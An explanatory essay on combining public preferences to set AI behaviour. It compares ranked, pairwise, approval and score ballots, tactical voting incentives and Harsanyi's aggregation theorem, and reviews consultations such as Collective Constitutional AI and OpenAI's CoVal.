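# Setting AI Values from Public Preferences: Scoring Rules that Record Strength Compared with Ranked and Pairwise Methods

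## Which ballots and rules are being compared?

Companies train AI assistants to favour some responses over others, and for many requests the public disagrees about which response is right. One way to decide is to ask many people and combine their answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should combine the answers using tools from social choice theory, the study of how to turn a group's votes, preferences or judgements into a collective decision. The field took shape in eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival methods of counting votes.

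People's answers can enter a model in more than one way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and developers fit a second model to predict those judgements, then train the assistant towards outputs with high predicted ratings. In constitutional AI, developers train the model towards a written list of principles, which leaves open who decides what goes on the list. Either way, somebody has to choose a ballot, which sets what people may write down, and a rule for turning the ballots into one result. Most voting theory assumes ballots that record only an order of preference, and Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, objects that this discards how strongly people feel. Ballots that record strength may lead to better decisions, but they may also give people a new way to exaggerate.

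### Utility and intensity

An option is anything people vote on, whether a principle for the list, a policy for a class of requests, or one of several responses to the same prompt. A person's utility for an option is a number that represents how much she values it. Economists usually base these numbers on choices between gambles, so that the differences between the numbers are meaningful. Suppose a person's favourite option has utility 1 and her least favourite has utility 0. A third option has utility 0.9 if she is equally content to have it for certain or to take a lottery with a 90% chance of her favourite and a 10% chance of her least favourite. If she is equally content when the lottery has a 30% chance of her favourite and a 70% chance of her least favourite, the third option's utility is 0.3.

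Intensity is how much better a person finds one option than another. Two people can rank three options in the same order while one finds the middle option nearly as good as the best and the other finds it little better than the worst.

The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so multiplying all of one person's numbers by ten and adding three doesn't change the preferences they describe. Setting everyone's best option to 1 and worst to 0 fixes both. With three options, the only number left to specify for each person is the utility of their middle option. Adding utilities across people also requires assuming that the difference between the worst and best options counts equally for everyone. Kim adopts the 0-to-1 scale but leaves open whether it justifies comparisons between people. Below, welfare means the sum of all voters' utilities for the chosen option on this scale.

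### Four ballots

The simplest ballot is the pairwise choice, in which the voter sees two options and picks the one she prefers. People make this kind of choice in the basic form of RLHF, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it; other forms use rankings or scores. On a ranking ballot, the voter puts all the options in order, which also answers every pairwise question. On an approval ballot, she ticks as many options as she likes. On a score ballot, she gives each option a number within fixed limits, such as 0 to 100.

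A ranking and a set of ticks can record different information. A voter who ticks two of three options shows that she places both well above the third, or at least on the other side of some line, but not which of the two she prefers. Her ranking would show which one she prefers, but not where that line falls. In *Equilibrium and effectiveness of two-parameter scoring rules*, Giles and Postl (2014) object that approval voting, though it lets voters express intensity, does not convey their rankings unambiguously. A score ballot can record both the order of the options and the gaps between them if the scale is fine enough and the voter uses it.

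Ballots and rules that use only the order of the options are ordinal, and those that also use the strength of voters' preferences are cardinal. Kim formally defines a rule as ordinal if changing voters' utilities never changes the result as long as each voter's ranking stays the same.

### Rules for counting them

A positional scoring rule gives each rank a fixed number of points and elects the option with the highest total. *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs* (Halpern, Li and Procaccia, 2023) represents such a rule as a list of points that never increases from one rank to the next. With three options, plurality is (1, 0, 0), so only first places count, and the Borda count is (2, 1, 0). Only the relative spacing of the points affects the winner, so Borda also appears as (1, ½, 0) and (3, 2, 1).

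Pairwise majority, Condorcet's method, compares options two at a time to find which one more voters prefer. An option that beats every other is the Condorcet winner, but there may not be one. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, X, Y and Z. Four voters rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. X beats Y by 12 votes to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. This cycle leaves no Condorcet winner. Plurality elects Y, with nine first places, while Borda elects Z, with 25 points to 24 for Y and 20 for X. So the choice of rule can decide the outcome even when everyone uses the same type of ballot and reports their preferences truthfully.

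Borda and pairwise majority results can both be computed from complete pairwise data. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains that an option's Borda total is the number of times it is placed above another option, counted across all voters and rivals. Borda adds up the margins of the pairwise contests, while pairwise majority records only which option won each one.

The usual rule for score ballots is to add the scores and elect the option with the highest total. The same rule applied to approval ballots elects the option with the most ticks. Electowiki's *Approval voting* reports that some US municipalities have adopted this method.

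### The running example

One hundred people vote on how an assistant should handle a contested kind of request, such as questions about picking locks. It can refuse (R), answer with warnings (W) or answer in full (F). Fifty-five people prefer refusal, with utilities R = 1, W = 0.9 and F = 0. The other 45 prefer full answers, with utilities F = 1, W = 0.9 and R = 0. Everyone votes honestly.

All 55 in the larger group rank the options RWF, and all 45 in the smaller group rank them FWR. Nobody puts W first. R beats W by 55 to 45 and beats F by the same margin, so R is the Condorcet winner.

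| Rule | R | W | F | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 55 | 0 | 45 | R |
| Pairwise contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | R |
| Borda (2, 1, 0) | 110 | 100 | 90 | R |
| Score totals, W worth 0.9 to everyone | 55 | 90 | 45 | W |
| Score totals, W worth 0.3 to everyone | 55 | 30 | 45 | R |

The score totals come out differently because W is almost as good as the best option for all hundred people, while R is worthless to 45 of them. Total welfare is 90 under W and 55 under R.

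R can also be the best choice under the same rankings. Suppose that W is worth only 0.3 to everyone, perhaps because the warnings annoy one side and fail to reassure the other. The totals are then 55 for R, 30 for W and 45 for F, so R is best. The ballots are still 55 with RWF and 45 with FWR, so by Kim's definition an ordinal rule must give the same result as before. Any ranked method is therefore wrong in at least one of the two cases, and making it favour compromises more would not fix this. Randomising does not help either, since an ordinal lottery would pick W with the same probability whether W was worth 0.9 or 0.3.

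If W has utility *w* for every voter, its total is 100*w*, and it beats R when *w* is above 0.55. Under a positional rule that gives 1 point to the top rank, *s* to the middle and 0 to the bottom, W receives 100*s* points and wins when *s* is above 0.55. The two conditions have the same form, but *w* comes from the voters and *s* is chosen by whoever designs the rule. A positional rule therefore treats each voter's middle option as if it had a utility of *s*, and how well that works depends on how close *s* is to the voter's actual utility for that option.

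### The (A,B)-scoring rule

One family of rules falls between a fixed *s* and a free choice of score by letting each voter choose from two values. Myerson (2002), in *Comparison of Scoring Rules in Poisson Voting Games*, studied this family for elections with three candidates, and Giles and Postl call its members two-parameter scoring rules. Whoever runs the vote fixes two numbers, A and B, with 0 ≤ A ≤ B ≤ 1. Each voter then assigns the scores (1, A, 0) or (1, B, 0) to the three options in any order she chooses, and the option with the highest total wins.

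Choosing B raises the chance that the voter's middle option wins and lowers the chances of both her favourite and her least favourite. A voter who values the middle option at 0.9 gains from this, while one who values it at 0.3 loses. The choice between A and B therefore gives one piece of information about intensity that the ranking lacks. Kim uses it to sort voters by whether their utility for the middle option is above or below some cut-off.

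Several familiar rules are special cases. If A and B are equal the voter has nothing to choose, and the rule is an ordinary positional one. With A = B = 0 it is plurality, and with A = B = ½ it is Borda. With A = B = 1 everyone gives a full point to all options but one, which amounts to casting a vote against that one; this is negative voting. Approval voting has A = 0 and B = 1, since the voter may tick either her favourite alone or her top two. (Ticking everything or nothing would not affect which option wins.)

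The next table shows these rules applied to the running example, assuming that people choose B when W is worth more than ½ to them and A otherwise. R always has 55 points and F always has 45, so only the points for W change.

| Rule | A | B | Points for W if it is worth 0.9 | Winner | Points for W if it is worth 0.3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 0 | 0 | R | 0 | R |
| Borda | ½ | ½ | 50 | R | 50 | R |
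| Negative voting | 1 | 1 | 100 | W | 100 | W |
| Approval | 0 | 1 | 100 | W | 0 | R |
| An intermediate rule | ¼ | ¾ | 75 | W | 25 | R |

Negative voting elects the compromise in both cases, the opposite error to that of plurality and Borda. Only the rules with A below B elect the best option each time. A single binary signal from each voter is enough here, but this is an easy example because all the voters agree about how good W is.

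The cut-off of ½ was an assumption. It is obvious what an honest ranking ballot is, and an honest score ballot gives the voter's utilities, scaled to the limits. There is no equally clear standard for an approval ballot. A voter with utilities R = 1, W = 0.4 and F = 0 misstates nothing whether she ticks R alone or both R and W. So under an (A,B)-scoring rule, a cut-off must be stated before anyone can check whether a ballot is honest.

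In economics and statistics, "scoring rule" has a second meaning, unrelated to elections. *Dual Scoring*, by Chambers, Healy and Lambert, deals with proper scoring rules, which are payment schemes for eliciting probabilities. A forecaster states a chance of rain and receives a payment that depends on her forecast and on whether it rains. The scheme is proper if she maximizes her expected payment by stating her true belief. This works because we eventually observe whether it rained. No later event reveals whether W was really worth 0.9 to a voter, so payments of this kind cannot keep voters honest on a score ballot.

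### When is honesty in a voter's interest?

Every result so far assumes that people vote honestly. People who care about the outcome may do better by voting dishonestly, and voting theory has a strict and a looser standard for rules that remove this incentive.

The strict standard is strategy-proofness, which means that no voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other ballots contain. Borda fails this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* shows this with an example of 15 voters and four options, using 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. When everyone is honest, one voter's third choice beats her second choice by 52 points to 51. If she instead ranks her second choice first and the leader last, her second choice wins by 52 to 51.

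Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, when three or more options can win, a rule that always picks a single winner from voters' rankings is strategy-proof only if one voter dictates the outcome. But to manipulate the result, the voter in the encyclopedia's example had to know that a single point separated the two leaders. Halpern and colleagues observe that a voter may need perfect information about the other votes to manipulate successfully, and that a voter who is even slightly unsure may have no lie that helps often enough to be worth telling.

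The looser standard assumes that each voter knows her own utilities but has only probabilistic beliefs about everyone else's. Her strategy is a plan that assigns a ballot to each set of utilities she might have. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each voter, such that no voter, given her beliefs, expects to gain by changing her strategy if the others keep to theirs. There can be equilibria in which everyone exaggerates. A rule meets the looser standard, called Bayesian incentive compatibility, if honest reporting by everyone is one of its equilibria.

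A two-voter example from Kim shows how much the standards differ. The rule is Borda, with ties broken at random. Put in the terms of the running example, one voter values R at 1, W at 0.9 and F at 0, and the other submits FWR. If the first voter honestly submits RWF, all three options tie, and she gets (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3, or about 0.63, on average. If she falsely ranks W first and submits WRF, W wins outright and she gets 0.9. One such case is enough to show that the rule is not strategy-proof.

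But she does not know what the other voter will submit. Suppose the other voter is honest and she considers each of the six possible rankings equally likely. This is a neutral prior, meaning that she expects no option to be more popular than another. The option she ranks first then wins with probability 23/36, her second with probability 11/36, and her last with probability 2/36. Honesty therefore gives her favorite option the largest chance of winning, and her average utility is 0.91, against 0.88 for the lie. The same reasoning holds for the other voter and for any utilities that fit the ranking, so with these beliefs Borda is Bayesian incentive compatible. Halpern and colleagues call a rule "ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible" if honest rankings are best on average for every set of utilities consistent with them.

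Whether honest voting is an equilibrium depends on what the voters believe about each other's rankings. Kim also considers a case where both voters think that two of the options are popular, so each believes the other's ranking is almost certainly WFR or FWR, with equal chances. Against WFR, W wins whether our voter is honest or not. Against FWR, W wins if she lies, but an honest ballot produces the three-way tie. The honest ballot is now worth about 0.77 to her and the lie 0.9, so honest voting is no longer an equilibrium, although neither the rule nor her preferences have changed.

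## How have AI developers and researchers asked the public so far?

Since 2023, AI companies and research groups have asked the public how AI systems should behave, usually about a thousand people at a time. On some ballots, they recorded only which of two statements a person preferred, or whether the person agreed with a statement. On others, they asked for numbers but did not always use them in the count.

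### Ballots that recorded no strength

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a two-week vote in June 2023. The organisation, which works on public input into technology, ran the vote with OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond to them. The 1,000 participants matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. On the website All Our Ideas, they chose between statements about what would make AI safe for the public, one pair at a time, and could add their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the final 136 statements, and participants wrote the other 44, including the five that did best.

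All Our Ideas ranks statements by their ratio of wins to losses. If every participant had judged every pair, this would give the Borda order. But 136 statements make 9,180 pairs, so each person could judge only a small fraction. The top statement was that people should understand AI systems and not rely on what they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second, and a call to get rid of regulations came last.

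From these results the organisers conclude that people are "more concerned about good governance than specific risks". The votes show only that statements about oversight, understanding and governance won more often, on average, than statements about particular risks. A win counts the same whether the voter cared a lot or hardly at all. In the running example, R would come first whether W is worth 0.9 or 0.3. A speech on the website of PDIS, a digital unit of Taiwan's government, credits All Our Ideas with capturing "more nuanced preferences". The method makes people choose between things they may value equally highly, such as honesty and harmlessness, but it cannot record how hard the choice was.

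In the same year, the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic used a different ballot to write a constitution, the list of principles used in constitutional AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults voted on Polis, an online platform for public consultation. The team had screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants saw one statement at a time and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They could add a statement after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each, and moderators cut the pool to 275 statements.

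To pick the winners, the team first sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and found two. Each statement then received a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the rates of agreement in the groups:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), just below the team's cut-off of 0.723 for inclusion in the constitution. The team chose this cut-off to keep 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. Since neither share can exceed 1, a statement is excluded whenever less than 72.3% of either group agrees with it. This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it doesn't take into account how strongly that group feels.

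Suppose the two groups in the running example are the 55 people who prefer refusal and the 45 who prefer full answers, and each group rejects the other's favourite. R and F then score 0. If W is worth 0.9 to everyone, they will probably all click "agree", and W scores 1. If W is worth only 0.3, the result depends on what people take "agree" to mean. If they all find W tolerable and click "agree", W still scores 1, even though total welfare is 30 under W and 55 under R. An approval ballot has the same weakness.

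Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave all the principles equal weight even though some probably matter more to people than others. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. The team merged statements that expressed the same idea, which removed one possible sign of the idea's importance. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. One reason for merging them was that some people may have repeated an idea only because Polis had not shown them the earlier version.

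### Ballots that asked for strength

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, and rated criteria for a good response. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria and ratings as a dataset in *CoVal* on 14 January 2026.

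The ratings do record intensity. Participants scored six ready-made criteria per prompt from −10 to +10, and could write and score their own. The sign showed whether a response should do the thing or avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. For a prompt asking whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on average rated presenting arguments on both sides positively and taking a clear, one-sided stance negatively. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

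Hitzig and colleagues built two scoring systems from these ratings. In CoVal-full, each criterion that a response satisfies contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)^¼

and they divide the sum by the highest total a response could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but not in proportion. If 16 people rate a criterion at +5 on average, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. When a participant writes a criterion herself, nobody else rates it, so one that its author rates at +10 also contributes 10. A single enthusiast can therefore count for as much as sixteen people with moderate views. Averaging also hides conflict: if eight people give +10 and eight give −10, the criterion contributes nothing, just as it would if all sixteen were indifferent.

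CoVal-core is a shorter list. Language models and human reviewers merged overlapping criteria and kept the highest-rated ones that did not conflict, up to four per prompt. The ratings help decide which criteria get on the list, but every criterion on it counts equally in the score, no matter how strongly people care about it.

Researchers can also discard strength of preference after it has been collected. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, trained versions of Meta's Llama models on PRISM, an existing dataset in which people gave numerical scores to several replies from AI systems. Whenever one reply scored higher than another, the researchers recorded only that the rater preferred it, so a gap of one point produced the same training example as a gap of fifty. They suggest that later work could ignore small gaps, which may be noise,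 but the remaining gaps would still all count equally.

The DemPO method weights raters by who they are. One version uses sortition, which means choosing a panel by lottery, as some citizens' assemblies do. The lottery picks 145 of the 1,394 raters so that the panel roughly matches US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion, and training uses only the panel's preferences. The other version keeps all the raters and weights each one by their chance of selection. Raters with the same demographic profile get the same weight, however strongly they feel.

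*Inclusive.AI*, a system for group decisions about AI models, bases its design on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on proposals with tokens recorded on a blockchain. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) explores how to adapt DAOs to this purpose. A vote weighted by tokens shows how much influence a member holds rather than how much she cares. The paper also lists quadratic voting among the methods DAOs use. Quadratic voting can record strength of preference, because members may cast several votes on the same question at a rising price per vote. OpenAI and Anthropic used neither method in the consultations above.

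### Reasons to misreport

| Exercise | Participants | Ballot | Counting rule | Intensity recorded? | Reason to misreport? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Our Ideas, June 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Choice between two statements | Ratio of wins to losses | No | Yes: voting against a favourite's rivals |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Agree, disagree or pass | Agreement rates of two groups, multiplied | Only which side of a line | Yes: withholding agreement from rival statements |
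| CoVal, survey published 2025, criteria 2026 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranking of four responses; criteria rated −10 to +10 | Full: mean rating × fourth root of raters. Core: up to four criteria, counted equally | Yes, for criteria | Yes: extreme ratings move the average more |
| DemPO, February 2026 | 1,394 raters, or a panel of 145 | Numerical scores for responses | Training on pairs, weighted by rater or limited to a panel | Yes, then discarded | Little: raters gave their scores before the method existed |

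In the two 2023 exercises, organisers told All Our Ideas recruits that the results would inform decisions at leading AI labs, and told Polis participants that their votes would lead to rules for training a chatbot. Anyone who cared about the outcome therefore had some motive to vote tactically.

On All Our Ideas, a voter could help her favourite statement by voting against its strongest rival, even when she preferred that rival to the alternative on the screen. The same tactic works against Borda. On Polis, statements competed for a limited number of places, so withholding agreement from an acceptable statement could help a better one. A CoVal participant who would honestly rate a criterion at +4 can rate it +10 instead. With 16 raters, this raises the mean by 0.375 and the criterion's contribution by 0.75. One person using any of these tactics is unlikely to change much, but the effect grows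 if many people with similar views do the same.

### Effects on deployed models

OpenAI's 2025 survey has the clearest link to models in public use. The company asked a reasoning model to rank the same responses as the participants, according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

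OpenAI turned these gaps into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher drafted changes and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported the intention behind each change. Neither check used the ratings from −10 to +10. Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks such as mass manipulation. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it had adopted some changes and would include them in the next release of the Spec. It deferred or rejected others.

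OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so an amendment can affect deployed models. The August announcement includes no measurement of how much any model's behaviour changed as a result. Hitzig and colleagues used CoVal more narrowly, to score five versions of GPT-5-family models, and regard it as mainly a diagnostic and research tool.

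The other exercises were further from deployment. Anthropic trained two research models of about the size of Claude Instant, one on the public's constitution and one on its own. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two models did equally well at language and mathematics. In its response to the All Our Ideas report, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance on AI needs more thorough evaluation, but it named no change to a model. Sana and colleagues did DemPO purely as research. OpenAI has also paid for outside experiments. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, according to an event page, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*.

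### Would another ballot have changed the results?

None of the four exercises in the table used two different ballots for the same question, so their results cannot settle this. Anthropic came close to having a second set of votes, as its team built a prototype of the constitution exercise on All Our Ideas but switched to Polis just before launch. Anyone can apply other cut-offs or formulas to the published Polis votes, but the votes don't show how strongly people agreed. OpenAI's data include both rankings and ratings, but participants ranked responses and rated criteria, so the rankings and ratings cover different options.

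The nearest thing to a comparison is between CoVal's two scoring systems. CoVal-full uses weights for intensity, and CoVal-core uses equal weights. In a follow-up study on 140 of the prompts, 982 people saw up to 20 prompts each. For each prompt, they ranked the crowd's favourite response from the original survey and two new rewrites of it. Hitzig and colleagues checked how often the scores put two responses in the same order as the crowd did. CoVal-full matched the crowd's order for 75% of pairs and CoVal-core for 76%, and the two systems agreed on about 90% of pairs. On the four responses in the original survey, CoVal-full did slightly better, at 61% against 58%.

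Strength may matter more than this result suggests. CoVal-core also depends on the ratings, since they determined which criteria were kept, and the two systems differ in the number and wording of their criteria as well as in their weights. The three responses to each prompt were also much alike, since two were rewrites of the third. The researchers worked out the crowd's order by averaging the positions people gave each response, much as Borda does, so a scoring system would get no credit on that measure for picking up differences in intensity that rankings miss.

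Sana and colleagues varied the counting rule instead. They tested their models against 75 principles from Huang and colleagues' public constitution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, producing 15,000 rankings. The researchers combined these rankings using six methods, including Borda, and the model trained on the 145-person panel came first under all six. But the rankings came from an AI judge rather than the raters, and all six methods use only order, so their agreement does not show what would happen if strength of preference counted.

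## Should strength of preference count?

In the running example, a majority of 55 to 45 prefers refusal (R) to an answer with warnings (W), and W is worth 0.9 to everyone. If W is chosen instead of R, each of the 55 people loses 0.1 and each of the other 45 gains 0.9, so the losses total 5.5 and the gains total 40.5. Whether W should win depends on whether large benefits to a minority can outweigh small losses to a majority. Nitzan and Nitzan say that a voting rule should let a simple majority get its way and should also protect a minority with strong enough preferences. They argue that the conflict between these two principles underlies the dispute between supporters of majority rule and supporters of scoring rules such as Borda.

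### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that Harsanyi (1955) published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. She can rank any two lotteries, her rankings are consistent, and her preference between two lotteries stays the same if both are mixed with a third in the same proportion. Numbers then exist such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.
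2. The group's preferences, or those of an impartial observer, satisfy the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is the Pareto indifference condition.

The conclusion is that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

In *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem*, Suzuki states a version of the theorem with the strong Pareto condition, which makes every person's weight positive. Under this condition, the group must also prefer whatever benefits someone and harms nobody.

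If two lotteries give everyone the same utilities, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group's utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between lotteries X and Y, each person's utility for the toss is the average of her utilities for X and Y, and the group's utility is likewise the average of its utilities for X and Y. Averaging two lists of individual utilities must therefore average the corresponding group utilities, and the same holds for unequal odds. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, has this property.

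The theorem doesn't show that the weights are equal, or that the numbers measure how well people's lives go. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses the second limitation, which the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection". A cautious person will give up a good chance of her favourite option to be sure of the middle one, so the middle option gets a high utility even if she would enjoy it no more than a bolder person would. The objection matters less if the aim is to satisfy people's preferences than if it is to make them happy.

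As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount, the economist Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi's results had little relevance to social ethics. One of his objections was that the weights might change whenever people's utilities changed, in which case the formula would not be utilitarian. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem for rules that must handle every possible set of utilities, and argued that at least one of Sen's major objections no longer holds.

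The premise about the group is easier to doubt. Suppose two patients equally need a medicine and there is only one dose. Tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving the dose to one of them, but under expected utility theory a toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. A defender of the theorem can answer that having had a fair chance is part of what each patient gets, so the outcome after a toss differs from the outcome without one.

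The premise about individuals is also demanding, since people may be unable to rank everything. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon represent such a person with a set of utility functions instead of one, and derive a set of weighted sums for the group. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) adds that, under a version of the Pareto principle, the group cannot ignore any combination of functions from these sets. For example, if a voter can say only that W is worth between 0.3 and 0.9 to her, the group cannot consider only 0.9.

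People also disagree about facts. One voter may score W highly because she thinks warnings deter burglars, while another thinks they don't. Several economists found that Harsanyi's result does not hold when people's beliefs differ as well as their values. A Pareto condition then rules out any such aggregation without a dictator. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restore the weighted sum, for utilities and separately for beliefs, by changing the Pareto condition. An organiser who wants to know only how much people care about outcomes would have to ask separately what they expect to happen.

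### Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

Many economists reject summing utilities because they think nobody can compare utilities between people. Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, quote Kenneth Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Arrow therefore allowed only rankings as inputs, and asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. He also required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, that no single person dictate the result, and that the group's order of two options depend only on how each person orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all these conditions.

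Borda's method fails the independence condition. In the running example, R beats W by 110 points to 100. Suppose the 45 people who rank the options FWR switch to WFR and nobody else changes. Every voter still ranks W and R in the same order, but W now has 145 points and beats R. Condorcet complained in 1788 that Borda's method uses comparisons with a third candidate, Jack, to decide between Peter and Paul. Borda had defended the method by appealing to strength of preference. If all we know is that a voter ranks B between A and C, he argued, we have no reason to place B nearer to one than to the other, so we should treat the two gaps as equal.

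Arrow's impossibility result depends on excluding strength of preference. If people's utilities can be compared, adding them produces a complete group ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, and the order of any two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. However, a common scale for comparing utilities is hard to find.

Relative utilitarianism sets each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0 before adding the scores. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed in 1999 that it is the only method that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries. It gives a locksmith whose work depends on full answers the same range as someone who will never ask about locks, and this can decide the result. When W is worth 0.3, R beats F by 55 to 45, but if the range for the 45 were a quarter larger, F would win with 56.25.

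The 0-to-1 scale also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. With only R and W, the 55 give R a 1 and W a 0, the 45 do the reverse, and R wins. If the organisers add F, both groups now give W a 0.9, and W beats R by 90 to 55, although F comes last. With two options the method is majority rule, however strongly the minority feels. Strength of preference affects the scores only when there is a third option to compare against, so whoever writes the list has some control over how much it counts.

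Equal ranges are best defended as a decision to give everyone the same say, since nobody has measured everyone's stakes and found them equal. Rankings also require comparing people, because a majority vote treats each person's preference between R and W as equally important. For rules that use only rankings, *Optimal Social Choice Functions* analyzes the worst case, and researchers call a rule's worst-case loss of welfare its distortion.

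One method asks voters to compare the strengths of their preferences instead of giving numbers. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) includes an order of intensities in people's preferences and uses a generalised Borda count to turn this into points. With three options, a voter would say whether the step from her best option to her middle one is larger than the step from her middle option to her worst. An (A,B)-ballot with a cut-off of ½ gives the same information.

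### Equal votes and equal standing

Another objection is that a vote expresses equal standing as well as information. On this view, each person has the same authority over the decision, and feeling strongly should not give anyone more. In the contest between R and W, with W worth 0.9, each of the 45 people moves the totals nine times as far as each of the 55.

But everyone has the same ballot. A voter in the larger group puts 0.1 between R and W and 0.9 between W and F, while a voter in the smaller group puts 0.9 and 0.1. Each voter's two gaps total 1, so a voter with little influence on one contest has more on the other. This will not persuade someone who believes that 55 people are entitled to overrule 45 simply because there are more of them. The case for that belief is stronger in an election, where the vote itself confers authority, than in a consultation such as OpenAI's, where the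 company reviewed the proposals and kept the final say.

### Fanatics and meddlers

Adding utilities can also reward extreme views. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, list as a drawback of the sum that it favours the strong opinions of minority groups, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. On a scale without limits, one voter who claimed an extra 36 points for R would overturn W's lead of 90 to 55. Fixed limits stop a few purists from defeating a compromise, but a large bloc still can. On the 0-to-1 scale, R would win if at least 39 of the 55 people valued W at 0 instead of 0.9.

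Limits on scores do not filter out preferences by their content. Someone who never asks about locks may give F a 0 because she disapproves of other people learning about them. Many philosophers think that preferences about how others live should count for less, or not at all. Harsanyi himself later argued for excluding antisocial preferences, such as those based on spite or envy.

Ranked ballots also count such wishes, and they give weak ones the same weight as strong ones. A mildly disapproving voter who ranks R above F cancels out someone who badly needs the answer. Organisers who want to protect private choices have to do so before the vote, whichever ballot they use, either by taking some options off the list or by asking each respondent what the assistant should do for her rather than for everyone.

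### Are moral judgements amounts of wanting?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the whole practice of treating values as preferences. They describe four "preferentist" assumptions: people act roughly as if maximising a utility function, rational agents should maximise expected utility, aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying her preferences, and aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

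They object that people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty or cruelty, and that a number leaves those reasons out. Some values may also lack a common measure. A judgement about one norm, such as "assistants should not deceive", also differs from a preference between outcomes that takes everything into account.

The rating scale in OpenAI's CoVal dataset shows how counting strength of preference could go wrong. Suppose raters give +10 to "do not deceive the user" and +4 each to a friendly tone, short paragraphs and a clear summary. If the same number of people rate each criterion, a deceptive response that meets all three style criteria scores 12, while an honest response that meets none of them scores 10. This result is fair if raters meant that avoiding deception is two and a half times as important as a friendly tone, but it misrepresents their views if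 they meant that nothing could make up for deception.

Ranking whole responses works better than scoring for a rater who puts honesty first, because she can place every honest response above every deceptive one. But rankings, like scores, omit her reasons and require her to compare everything, so these objections to scoring do not favour ordinal ballots in general. Organisers could instead treat some principles as fixed requirements and collect scores only for the rest.

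Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. An assistant for trainee locksmiths and one for schoolchildren could then have different policies on lockpicking, and fewer disputes would have to end with one group overruling another. But a general-purpose assistant would still need a policy on lockpicking, and if negotiation fails, that policy has to be decided by a vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues outline a direction for research rather than a finished alternative, and they say they do not aim to settle any single thesis.

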